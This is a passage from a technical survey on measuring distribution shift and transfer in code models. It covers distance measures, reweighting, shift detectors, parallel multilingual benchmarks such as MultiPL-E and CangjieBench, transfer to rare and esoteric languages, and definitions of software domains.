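Counting only words, the five-line function has 13, of which eight are names that the placeholders replace. The other five have the same share in both versions. The distance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{13}+\frac{8}{13}\right)\approx 0.62.$$

The version with the `while` loop is at a distance of 0.41 from the original. Both rewrites leave the result unchanged for a list. Rewriting `a - b` as `b - a` usually changes the result, but the distance is 0 because the measure does not depend on order.

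The distances in GenCodeSearchNet (Diera et al.) show the same weakness on a larger scale. Python with neutral names is 0.537 from the Python fine-tuning set and JavaScript is 0.548, which is nearly equal even though one test changes the names and the other changes the language. R is much further, at 0.803, but the distance doesn't show how much of that comes from the language, the statistical vocabulary or the small size of the set.

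#### Why small samples look further away

Small samples exaggerate the distance between distributions. Suppose a source uses two tokens equally often and we draw two tokens from it. Half the time we get one of each, and the measured distance from the source is 0. Otherwise we get the same token twice, and the distance is 0.5. The average measured distance is therefore 0.25, even though the sample came from the source itself.

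With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a sample of $n$ independent draws, the average distance between the sample and its own source is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}.$$

Diera and colleagues used RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The number of tokens in each test set is the number of examples multiplied by their average length.

| Test set | Measured code distance | Code tokens | Upper limit on sampling error |
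|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTest (renamed Python) | 0.537 | 3.4 million | 0.06 |
| CodeSearchNet JavaScript | 0.548 | 1.6 million | 0.09 |
| CodeSearchNet Ruby | 0.561 | 0.3 million | 0.20 |
| StatCodeSearch (R) | 0.803 | 0.14 million | 0.30 |

The real error is probably much smaller than these limits, because a few tokens make up most code. But tokens tend to repeat within a function, so they aren't independent draws. R would probably still be the furthest away after a correction, but the gap of 0.011 between renamed Python and JavaScript is too small to interpret.

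The distance for an ordinary test set of the same size is a better guide. GenCodeSearchNet hints at what that distance might be. It reports 0.127 for the descriptions in AdvTest, even though nobody altered them and they came from the same source and went through the same cleaning as the fine-tuning descriptions.

#### Letting a classifier find the difference

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell which data set an example came from, then test it on examples it hasn't seen. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference. With equal numbers from each set, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is now the distance between the distributions of whole examples instead of single tokens. An accuracy of 80% therefore means a distance of at least 0.6.

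The classifier can take word order and structure into account, which token counts can't. A weak classifier also understates the distance, whereas errors in token counts overstate it. But the classifier may detect a difference that has no effect on the task. If every test file and no training file began with the same copyright notice, the classifier would reach 100% accuracy, even though a search model might be unaffected.

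### Reweighting, and splitting a drop into parts

Distance describes the inputs. Importance weighting tries to predict the score on them, using only labelled data from the training distribution. Each example gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so that inputs which are more common in the test count for more. Suppose that 80% of the functions in the original data are short and 20% are long, and a model gets 5% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones wrong. Its error rate is 8%. If half the functions in the new data are long, short functions get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The predicted error rate is

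$$0.8\times0.625\times5\%+0.2\times2.5\times20\%=12.5\%.$$

The prediction is right if the shift is purely covariate and length is the only relevant difference. It becomes less precise as the weights become more unequal. In this example, 1,000 weighted examples give about as precise an estimate as 640 unweighted ones.

The method fails when the two distributions don't overlap. If the original data contain no function with placeholder names, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero for every function in the renamed test, so there are no such examples to reweight. Near-perfect separation of the two sets by the classifier is a warning sign, because a handful of examples then get enormous weights and the estimate is useless.

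With some labelled test data, the same reasoning can divide a drop into two parts. Let $e(x)$ be the model's error rate on inputs of type $x$. The total change in error is

$$\sum_x\big[p_{\text{test}}(x)-p_{\text{train}}(x)\big]e_{\text{train}}(x)+\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\big[e_{\text{test}}(x)-e_{\text{train}}(x)\big].$$

The first sum is the part of the change in error that comes from a different mix of inputs, and the second is the part that comes from different results on the same type of input. If the model in the example actually gets 15% of the new functions wrong, its error has risen by 7 points. The larger share of long functions explains 4.5 of those points. The other 2.5 could come from changed labels or from any difference that the "short" and "long" categories don't capture, such as a new library.

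This division also requires the two sets to overlap, because $e_{\text{train}}(x)$ is undefined for inputs that never occurred in training. Some methods therefore compare only the range of inputs that both sets share and report the rest of the drop as a third part. For a renamed test, the third part would be the entire drop. Paired rewriting avoids this problem by copying each label from the original, so if the rewriting preserves the right answer, the labels can't contribute to the drop.

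### Detecting a shift is a different problem from surviving it

Once a model is in use, incoming code has no labels, so developers would like an automatic warning when that code looks unfamiliar. A detector scores each example for unfamiliarity. AUROC measures the detector's performance as the probability that a randomly chosen shifted example scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

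Shi and colleagues tested nine detectors on the classification tasks. Under the syntax shift, all nine averaged below 59%, even though that shift reduced task accuracy by up to 15.7 points. With a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary code, the detectors caught no more than 16% of shifted examples under any shift, compared with 5% expected by chance.

However, this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 59% is an average over all the classification settings. These include defect and clone detection, where the syntax shift did little harm, and Python800, where scores rose. Shift detection may have been better on Python75 alone. In search, the more harmful shift was also easier to detect. The similarity between a query and its best match detected the damaging token shift with an AUROC of 87.3%, but the nearly harmless syntax shift with only 50.5%.

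Measuring how far the data has shifted, or how easily the shift can be detected, can't safely replace a labelled test. In the film-review example from Larson and Shah, a classifier could separate the training and test sentences almost perfectly, yet the accuracy of the model being tested didn't fall. Shi and colleagues' highest AUROC, 99.3% for the language shift, came from a signal that requires the correct translation, which a tool in use wouldn't have.

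In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results with detectors built for pairs of descriptions and code. COOD trains only on ordinary pairs and flags a pair when the vectors for its description and code are far apart. COOD+ also trains on unfamiliar pairs, about 1% as many as the ordinary ones. The tests covered four kinds of unfamiliar pair: pairs from Stack Overflow instead of GitHub, mismatched pairs, descriptions with broken grammar, and code with bugs. COOD detected three of the four kinds moderately well, while COOD+ detected all four.

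When Yan and colleagues replaced 15% of a search test with such examples, a fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT's performance fell by about 5%. Filtering the test with their detectors raised performance above its original level. But a mismatched pair has no right answer, so removing it raises the score without improving the search. The detectors also learn the similarity between a description and its code, so mismatches are easier for them to detect than a change of syntax in a correct pair. COOD+ was trained with examples of unfamiliar data, so its results are weaker evidence about shifts that nobody anticipated.

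## Testing transfer between programming languages

To test transfer between programming languages, designers need the same problems in every language, with test cases that accept and reject the same behaviour. Otherwise a lower score in Ruby than in Python may only mean that the Ruby problems are harder. Researchers who rename the variables in a function can compare the result with the original, but designers of a cross-language test have to create the matching versions.

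Many multilingual test sets don't have the same tasks in every language. CodeSearchNet's Go functions do different things from its Ruby functions. McEval has about 50 tasks in each of its 40 languages, but they aren't the same tasks. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) therefore built McEval-Hard, which they describe in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*. They collected McEval's hard tasks from all 40 languages, removed duplicates, tasks without tests and tasks that only made sense in one language, and translated the remaining 227 into nine languages.

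### How MultiPL-E translates problems, and what changes

The best-known parallel set is MultiPL-E, which Cassano and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, and now covers 24 languages. For each language, a small program translates the function's first line, description and unit tests, but not the solution, which the model has to write. If the Python test checks that `add(2, 3)` returns 5, the Ruby test checks the same thing.

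When Giagnorio and colleagues extended the set to two new languages, they dropped 6 of 161 HumanEval problems and 27 of 399 MBPP problems as too specific to Python. Problem descriptions also need adapting. A Python list corresponds to an "Array" in MoonBit, one of the new languages, so a description copied word for word would name the wrong type.

A translated first line can also give the model information that the Python version lacks. In one MoonBit problem, the model must compute the volume of a cube and is given the line `fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int`. A model that was not trained on MoonBit can guess the body, `return l * l * l;`, because the same line works in Java.

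Two teams translating the same problems can end up with different tests. Two benchmarks include HumanEval translated into Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in 2024. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept all 164 problems by using a Cangjie type that accepts any value. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) dropped nine because Cangjie's type system is stricter than Python's.

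Contest problems whose solutions read and print text avoid most of this work, because the same input and output files work for every language. Ivanova and colleagues used such problems to extend LiveCodeBench, and Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, counted 499 of them in LiveCodeBench's sixth version. However, these problems test little besides algorithms. For code search, a parallel test also needs parallel distractors, so that every wrong candidate in the Python pool has a counterpart in the Ruby pool.

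### Skill in a language and transfer into it

A score on a parallel set measures a model's skill in a language. A model that solves 70% of the Ruby problems may do so because it trained on a lot of Ruby. Transfer is the change in its Ruby score that results from training on the task in another language, so measuring it requires testing the model on Ruby before and after that training.

A transfer matrix collects these scores, with a row for each training language and a column for each test language. The percentages in this example are invented.

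| Task training in | Score on Python | Score on Ruby |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40 | 20 |
| Python | 55 | 23 |
| Ruby | 46 | 30 |

Let $A(s,t)$ be the score on target language $t$ after task training in source language $s$, and $A(0,t)$ the score without task training. Normalised transfer is

$$N(s\to t)=\frac{A(s,t)-A(0,t)}{A(t,t)-A(0,t)}.$$

From Python to Ruby, this gives

$$\frac{23-20}{30-20}=0.3.$$

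So training in Python brings 30% of the improvement on Ruby that training in Ruby would bring. From Ruby to Python the value is 6/15, or 0.4, so transfer needn't be symmetric. A negative value means training in the source language made performance on the target language worse, and a value above 1 means it helped more than training in the target language did.

All three scores in the formula come from the same Ruby problems, so it doesn't matter whether the Python problems are easier. The two training sets should be the same size, though, and the model has to start from the same state each time. The ratio also becomes unstable when training in the target language has little effect. If training in Ruby had raised the score only from 20 to 21, the same three-point gain from Python would give a ratio of 3. Researchers should therefore publish the three scores as well as the ratio.

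GenCodeSearchNet has no comparable score for a model trained on Ruby, so its results don't allow this calculation.

### Reinforcement learning that stays in one language

In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well reinforcement learning in one programming language transfers to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 6,617 problems from the contest site Codeforces and tested it on 377 others. The experiment used 11 languages, with Go, PHP and Ruby as targets. Training in the target language steadily raised the score. Training in another language, averaged over the ten possible sources, barely helped and sometimes lowered it. The same pattern appeared when they started from the base model and fine-tuned it themselves.

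The researchers suspected that the model needed better preparation before reinforcement learning. Their method, Parallel-SFT, adds equivalent programs in several languages to the fine-tuning data. A larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, translated Python solutions into the other languages, and the researchers kept only the translations that passed the tests. They then compared mixtures that each contained 142,000 code examples covering the same 3,111 questions.

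| Fine-tuning mixture | Languages | Questions seen in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | Python or C++ | 3,111 |
| Non-parallel | eight | about 389, different in each |
| Parallel | the same eight | 3,111, the same in each |

None of these mixtures contained Go, PHP or Ruby. With C++ as the source for reinforcement learning, the non-parallel mixture transferred better to those three languages than C++ alone, and the parallel mixture transferred best. With Python as the source, the parallel model did better on the other seven languages in its mixture than models whose code training was all in the target language. Wu and colleagues report these gains as training curves, and the models were fine-tuned differently, so we can't calculate normalised transfer from them.

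The method didn't reduce performance in the source language. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, the parallel model solved 12.4% of the Python problems and the non-parallel model 12.5%.

The two eight-language mixtures also differ in how many questions they cover in each language. Both have about 17,750 examples per language, but the parallel mixture's examples cover eight times as many questions. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on more kinds of problem in each language rather than on the same problem in several languages. The source-only mixture shows that wide coverage in one language isn't enough, but wide coverage in eight might be. A mixture with a different set of 3,111 questions for each language would separate these explanations.

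For code generation, this kind of transfer is mainly of scientific interest. Codeforces problems and their tests don't depend on a language, so anyone who wants a better Ruby model can run the reinforcement learning in Ruby. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which the model judges whether a submitted program is correct. The training data for this task are programs in a particular language, and few are available for rare languages. The results followed a similar pattern to those for code generation.

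They also looked for a cause inside the model. For 312 new programs, each translated into Go, PHP and Ruby, they checked whether the program's vector was closer to its translation's vector than to any other program's. This happened most often after parallel fine-tuning, especially in the model's middle layers. Better-aligned vectors and better transfer therefore occur together, but the experiment didn't change one while holding the other constant, so it can't show that alignment causes transfer.

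### Choosing a source language

Averaging results over ten source languages can hide one that transfers well. According to *Beyond Language Boundaries* (Yun, Gu and colleagues, 2025), Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared source and target pairs across 41 languages and four tasks to work out how to choose a source language. Wu and colleagues describe transfer as mainly positive in earlier studies, which mostly covered tasks such as search. For writing code with large models, however, they cite Baltaji and colleagues' finding that including examples from another language in the prompt often gave worse results than including none. This is consistent with the failure of reinforcement learning to transfer.

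Yun and colleagues tried to predict which language pairs would transfer well from how similar the languages were. They listed 21 features, such as loops and function returns, and had GPT-4o write 100 snippets for each feature in each of 19 languages. They turned the snippets into vectors with an embedding model and used the vectors to calculate how close the languages were. On average, Go was closest to the other languages and Haskell was furthest from them. The languages fell into six families, one of which contained C, C++, Java and Swift.

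To test the predictions, they fine-tuned StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on either Java or Python. They then measured code summarisation and search in Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript. Scores rose by 5% to 20% over the model without fine-tuning. Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java, and AppleScript gained more from Python, as predicted from the similarities between the languages.

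Some of the overall gain may come from learning what a summary should look like, which a model would learn from any source language. The difference between Java and Python is better evidence that language similarity helps transfer, but it comes from only two source languages and a handful of targets. Language family alone doesn't predict the difference, since Kotlin is in a different family from Java. Yun and colleagues didn't train a model on the target languages, so a 10% gain could be most of what was achievable or only a small part.

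### Gleam and MoonBit

The languages discussed so far all appear in ordinary pretraining corpora. The June 2026 study by Giagnorio and colleagues covers Gleam and MoonBit, which hardly appear in them. Gleam had its first stable release in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler became available that December. The table gives the number of GitHub repositories in each language and the range of scores on McEval-Hard for GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B.

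| Language | Repositories | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0–1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | about 1% |

How well models do in a language depends partly on the amount of public code. Models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of the 12 comparisons across three benchmarks, although R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python.

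In Gleam and MoonBit, most failed programs had syntax errors, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In most of the other languages, fewer than 10% of failed programs had them.

Examples or documentation in the prompt helped little on the hard problems, particularly in Gleam. Further pretraining worked better, even though the researchers could find only 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit. It has to start from a base model, because training an instruction-tuned model in this way damages its ability to follow instructions. They restored that ability by adding the difference between the parameters of the published instruction model and those of the base model:

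$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{base, further pretrained}}+(W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{base}}).$$

| Model | Language | Further pretraining | With instruction weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Gleam | 12.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | MoonBit | 25.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Gleam | 4.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | MoonBit | 19.9% | 19.8% |
| Mean | | 15.6% | 25.2% |

The larger model ended up writing MoonBit about as well as its instruction-tuned version writes Racket (33.0%). The added weights also transferred successfully between languages. They doubled the larger model's Gleam score, although the instruction training that produced them must have included very little Gleam.

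After further pretraining, the models still failed on most of the problems, but fewer than a fifth of these failures were due to grammatical errors. Learning the grammar was therefore necessary but not sufficient for solving the problems.

### Cangjie with and without help

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. CangjieBench, which Cheng and colleagues first released in March 2026, tests somewhat newer models and compares several ways of helping them. It combines the 164 HumanEval problems with 84 that require a whole class. Cheng and colleagues left out another 16 class problems that depended on Python libraries, such as those for databases or images, because replacements would have tested the libraries rather than the models.

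The first column of figures below shows GPT-5's score when it had only a description in words. The other columns classify the first error in each failed program across all the models tested.

| Help | Solved by GPT-5 | Syntax of another language | Wrong library call | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 83.9% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| Syntax sheet | 50.4% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved code | 33.9% | 56.6% | 32.5% | 8.2% |
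| Retrieved documentation | 26.2% | 60.9% | 26.4% | 4.6% |
| Agent with documentation and compiler | 66.9% | 46.1% | 30.0% | 13.3% |

The 2,146-token syntax sheet helped GPT-5 more than searching a large collection of Cangjie code did. Without the sheet, models left out the parentheses around conditions, as in Python, and the compiler rejected the code.

Across six models, the sheet cut failures caused by foreign syntax from about 1,190 to 280, but failures caused by wrong library calls rose from about 175 to 330. The sheet probably exposed library errors rather than making the models worse at using libraries, because each program counts only under its first error, and many had previously failed before a library call could cause one.

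Including a correct Python solution in the prompt sometimes lowered scores. With the syntax sheet, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the HumanEval problems from the description alone but only 44.5% when it also had the Python code. The share of programs that compiled fell by a similar amount, so the model seems to have copied Python conventions. When GPT-5 worked as an agent and could correct such errors, adding the Python code raised its score on the class problems from 32.1% to 58.3%.

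Making several separate attempts can be a better use of extra computation than running an agent, but only if tests are available to pick out a correct attempt. Ten separate attempts with the syntax sheet solved 96.3% of the HumanEval problems at least once, compared with 84.8% for one run of the GPT-5 agent, which used about eight times as many tokens.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* reports a similar benefit from tools on its own Cangjie problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the generation problems unaided, 66% when it could search the documentation repeatedly and 82% when it could also run code. Its unaided score is far above GPT-5's 6.7% on nearly the same HumanEval problems. The different set-ups may explain some of this gap, but Claude may also have seen more Cangjie in training. Choosing a recently released language therefore doesn't remove the need to check for contamination.

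### Esoteric languages and newer agents

Recent models are strong enough that a moderately rare language may not lower their scores at all. Wu, Anderson and Guha gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, along with the tests. Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except that Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. But every model needed 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens for OCaml as for Python. A suite for agents should therefore report token use as well as accuracy.

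Esoteric languages provide a harder test of transfer. *EsoLang-Bench* contains 80 short problems that the best models solve completely in Python and JavaScript. Brainfuck, one of its esoteric languages, has only eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to agents that could edit files and run code any number of times. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

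| Help | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Agent with tools | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent got its near-perfect scores mostly by writing Python programs that produced Brainfuck code, and it reused parts of them from one problem to the next, so the scores don't show that it learned to write Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generating code this way, its Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29 of the 80 problems, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code. The agents were relying on their skill in a familiar language, which is a useful kind of transfer but differs from writing the target language directly. Whoever builds a suite has to specify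 whether it allows programs that generate the target code or requires models to write that code directly.

Some agents couldn't do this. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% over the four languages and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%, although all six agents tested were within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy, but solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper functions.

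Test languages can also be unfamiliar but practical, such as FORM, a symbolic algebra language that physicists use for long calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks, but GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of another set of 32 more self-contained tasks. The first result alone would have suggested that the models knew no FORM, so a suite needs more than one kind of task in each language.

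### Four explanations for weak transfer

There is strong evidence that models fail in new languages because they don't know the syntax. A two-thousand-token syntax sheet raised GPT-5's Cangjie score tenfold, and most failures in Gleam were syntax errors. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 56% of the Cangjie repair problems without help but translated none of the Java programs into Cangjie. A repair problem includes a nearly correct program, so the model has to write much less of the unfamiliar syntax. But missing syntax is a poor explanation for the failed transfer to Go, PHP and Ruby, because Llama-3.1 had seen all three in pretraining.

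After syntax, the next obstacle seems to be missing library knowledge. Once models had the syntax sheet, wrong library calls were their most common error in Cangjie. The benchmarks probably understate this problem, since their translators removed many of the tasks that needed libraries.

A third possibility is that models tie what they learn to the surface form of the code, so an improvement in Python doesn't carry over to equivalent Ruby code. The vectors in *Parallel-SFT* fit this explanation, as does the drop in GPT-5's Cangjie performance caused by Python solutions. There is a further hint in *EsoLang-Bench*, where three worked examples raised scores in the benchmark's languages by only 0.8 points on average. In an earlier study, by contrast, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

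The fourth explanation is that people use languages for different things. Wu and colleagues point out that a Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby, so pretraining data contain few equivalent programs. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied what the code was for. Doing so would mean testing every combination of language and domain, or pretraining two models on equal amounts of Ruby, with only one model's Ruby including code for the same purposes as the Python code.

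A disguised version of Python could separate the other three. An automatic converter would replace Python's keywords and punctuation with invented ones and change nothing else, so every problem would have an exact counterpart. Researchers would train a model on the task in ordinary Python, then test it on the disguised version under the following conditions.

| Test | Result | Explanation it supports |
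|---|---|---|
| Disguised syntax, with and without a syntax sheet | the sheet restores the score | missing syntax |
| Library functions renamed too, with the syntax sheet, with and without a list of the new names | the list restores the score | missing libraries |
| Sheet and list supplied, with and without earlier training on equivalent programs | only the earlier training restores the score | learning tied to surface form |

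The earlier training would have to use other languages and cover the same number of questions in both versions, which *Parallel-SFT* didn't ensure. The model would also have to work without tools, because an agent with tools could write ordinary Python and build the converter itself.

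## Testing transfer between software domains

People use different programming languages for different purposes, so a test in a new language often changes the domain too. To test transfer between domains alone, designers keep the language and task the same and change the code's source or purpose. They first have to decide what counts as a different domain.

### Six definitions of a domain

| Definition | How to determine it | Example of a shift | Weakness |
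|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | file path | from a project's parser to its user interface | a folder can contain almost anything |
| Project | repository name | from one web framework to another | projects copy each other's code |
| Organisation | account that owns the repository | from one company's code to another's | one company may make unrelated products |
| Library | import statements | from code that uses NumPy to code that uses Django | the same library serves many purposes |
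| Field of use | judgement | from web servers to scientific simulations | fields overlap |
| Kind of task | usually the website the code came from | from contest solutions to application code | length and style change as well |

Metadata is enough for the first three domains. They are also nested, so a function from a new organisation always comes from a new project. But an organisation can own many projects, so a split by project, like the one in CodeSearchNet, can put code from the same organisation in both the training and test sets.

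A program can extract import statements, but someone has to decide which libraries belong together. Field of use requires the most judgement, since a browser game that teaches statistics could belong to three fields. Two people should label a sample independently, and the suite should include their rate of agreement. Labelling by field can be worth the effort because users often think in terms of fields. A chemist choosing a search tool will learn more from scores by scientific field, which *Scientific Code Search at Scale* reports, than from scores on unfamiliar repositories.

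Holding out whole projects or organisations is a better match for a company that wants to use a tool on its private code. The code completion test in WILDS holds out projects, and accuracy on class and method names fell by 7.5 percentage points on the unfamiliar repositories. Accuracy over all tokens would probably fall less, because programmers invent many of these names for a particular project, while keywords such as `return` are the same everywhere.

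### Adapting a model to a new organisation

*Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compares folders, repositories and organisations as domains. It uses the JavaScript part of CodeSearchNet and removes every test domain that also appears in the training data. Each remaining domain needed at least 96 functions to provide separate examples for adaptation, development and testing. Only 10 folders, 15 repositories and 8 organisations had that many.

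They adapted CodeT5, a model with 700 million parameters, using up to 32 examples from either the test domain or a random one. One method was LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. For Codex, which was much larger, they put up to eight examples in the prompt instead. Each cell below gives the score with random examples, then with examples from the test domain. Summaries are scored by BLEU and generated code by CodeBLEU.

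| Model and task | Folder | Repository | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 with LoRA, summarisation | 4.9 → 20.9 | 5.9 → 21.2 | 6.3 → 20.9 |
| CodeT5 with LoRA, generation | 15.4 → 16.4 | 15.0 → 19.0 | 14.8 → 16.6 |
| Codex, summarisation | 7.2 → 20.3 | 6.8 → 19.0 | 6.7 → 20.7 |
| Codex, generation | 16.8 → 25.7 | 17.5 → 24.6 | 16.8 → 23.9 |

The choice of definition made little difference to summarisation. One reason may be that CodeSearchNet splits its data by project, so even the test folders came from projects that were absent from the training set. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model handles a new part of a project it was trained on.

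#### Understanding the code or copying the house style

The large gains in summarisation may come more from learning how an organisation writes comments than from understanding its code. The reference summary is the comment that the function's programmers wrote, and BLEU scores a summary by the word sequences it shares with that comment. Suppose the reference is "Returns the order's total price" and a model writes "Compute the total price of an order". The summary is correct, but the longest sequence it shares with the reference is two words. The model would learn from a few of the organisation's examples to begin with "Returns", and its score would rise even if it understood the code no better.

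The results for Codex fit this explanation. Eight examples can't teach a model much about an unfamiliar codebase, but they are enough to show how its programmers write comments. CodeT5 gained only 1.8 points in generation for a new organisation, which also fits, because the output there is code.

Arakelyan and colleagues instead suggest that the gain is small because generation is harder for CodeT5, which makes the effect of the shift less noticeable. Codex gained 7 to 9 points in generation, so the domain evidently matters for code too. But matching the reference's wording also raises CodeBLEU, so some of that gain could come from copying local names and conventions.

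A matching test could distinguish understanding of the code from familiarity with house style. The model would choose the right description of a function from several written by the same organisation. All of them would follow the house style, so familiarity with it wouldn't help.

The models are long out of date, but one of the study's remedies could still be useful. For a new domain without documented functions, the researchers retrieved similar documented functions from the training data and used them as examples. This worked about as well as, or better than, using 8 or 16 documented examples from the domain itself. A team with undocumented code may therefore be able to adapt a model using other people's documentation.

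### From contest problems to code that calls libraries

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) examines a change in the kind of task, using contest problems from LiveCodeBench and practical tasks from BigCodeBench, where programs have to call libraries. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs for each problem and then judged each program with a single "Yes" or "No".

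The researchers trained predictors to judge, without running the program, whether it was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was right. One predictor, a probe, is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal vector just before the verdict. The table shows the probe's AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. The first score in each cell is for a probe trained on the same kind of data as the test, and the second is for one trained on the other benchmark or another language. The language test used the same contest problems in Python, C++ and Java.

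| Probe predicts | Model | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program correct | Qwen3-Coder | 0.688 → 0.656 | 0.844 → 0.697 | 0.878 → 0.790 |
| Program correct | gpt-oss | 0.649 → 0.575 | 0.793 → 0.690 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| Verdict right | Qwen3-Coder | 0.639 → 0.480 | 0.699 → 0.516 | 0.761 → 0.668 |
| Verdict right | gpt-oss | 0.507 → 0.478 | 0.829 → 0.476 | 0.774 → 0.668 |

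Comparing probes on the same test data prevents a common mistake. Qwen3-Coder's program probe scored 0.844 when trained and tested on LiveCodeBench, but 0.656 when it moved to BigCodeBench. Most of that drop comes from the new benchmark being harder for any probe:

$$0.844-0.656=(0.844-0.688)+(0.688-0.656)=0.156+0.032.$$

Only the 0.032 is a loss from training on the wrong benchmark. In the other direction, that loss is 0.147, because the probe trained on BigCodeBench scores 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, where a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scores 0.844. Comparing the BigCodeBench probe's own scores on the two benchmarks would hide this loss, since it scores slightly lower, 0.688, on BigCodeBench.

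Whether domain or language matters more depends on what the probe predicts. For verdicts, changing the benchmark lowered probe performance by an average of 0.17 with Qwen3-Coder and 0.19 with gpt-oss, while changing the language lowered it by 0.09 and 0.11. For program correctness, each change lowered performance by about 0.09 with Qwen3-Coder. With gpt-oss, changing the language lowered it by 0.17 and changing the benchmark by 0.09.

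#### Signals that survive the move

Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on six directions in the model's vector, chosen because copying their values from one input to another made the model give the other input's verdict. With Qwen3-Coder, this narrower probe kept more of its ability to predict verdicts in a new language, and its score fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. It had no significant advantage with gpt-oss. When the narrower probe was trained on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench verdicts and tested on BigCodeBench, it scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

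The model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to "Yes", is a strong baseline for predicting whether a program is correct. It needs no labelled training data, and its score hardly changed with the language, averaging 0.759 before the language shift and 0.755 after it for Qwen3-Coder. On BigCodeBench it scored 0.650, almost the same as the ordinary probe trained on LiveCodeBench. A team with no labelled programs from its own domain would therefore gain almost nothing by using that probe instead.

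A signal that needs no training can still depend on the domain. EigenScore, for example, uses the similarity between a model's attempts at a problem to predict whether the model can solve it. For Qwen3-Coder, it was no better than guessing on LiveCodeBench (0.504) but useful on BigCodeBench (0.658). For gpt-oss, it was useful on LiveCodeBench (0.660) but little better than guessing on BigCodeBench (0.518).

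The predictors also transfer partly because they detect which problems are hard for the model. A probe given only the problem, before Qwen3-Coder wrote any code, scored 0.891 across the three languages, while one also given the program scored 0.886. After a change of language, the predictors of program correctness scored 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 at ranking programs for the same problem. They can help a developer decide which problems need more testing, but are much less useful for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

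### Separating domain from language

Campos and colleagues changed the benchmark only in Python and the language only on contest problems, so their results don't show what happens when both change. A two-by-two design tests every combination. In this invented example, a model trained on contest problems in Python takes four tests:

| | Contest problems | Web applications |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 80% | 60% |
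| Ruby | 70% | 35% |

Let $A_{ld}$ be the score, where $l$ is 1 for a new language and 0 for a familiar one, and $d$ does the same for the domain. The average effect of a new language is

$$L=\frac{(A_{10}-A_{00})+(A_{11}-A_{01})}{2}=\frac{-10-25}{2}=-17.5,$$

and the average effect of a new domain is

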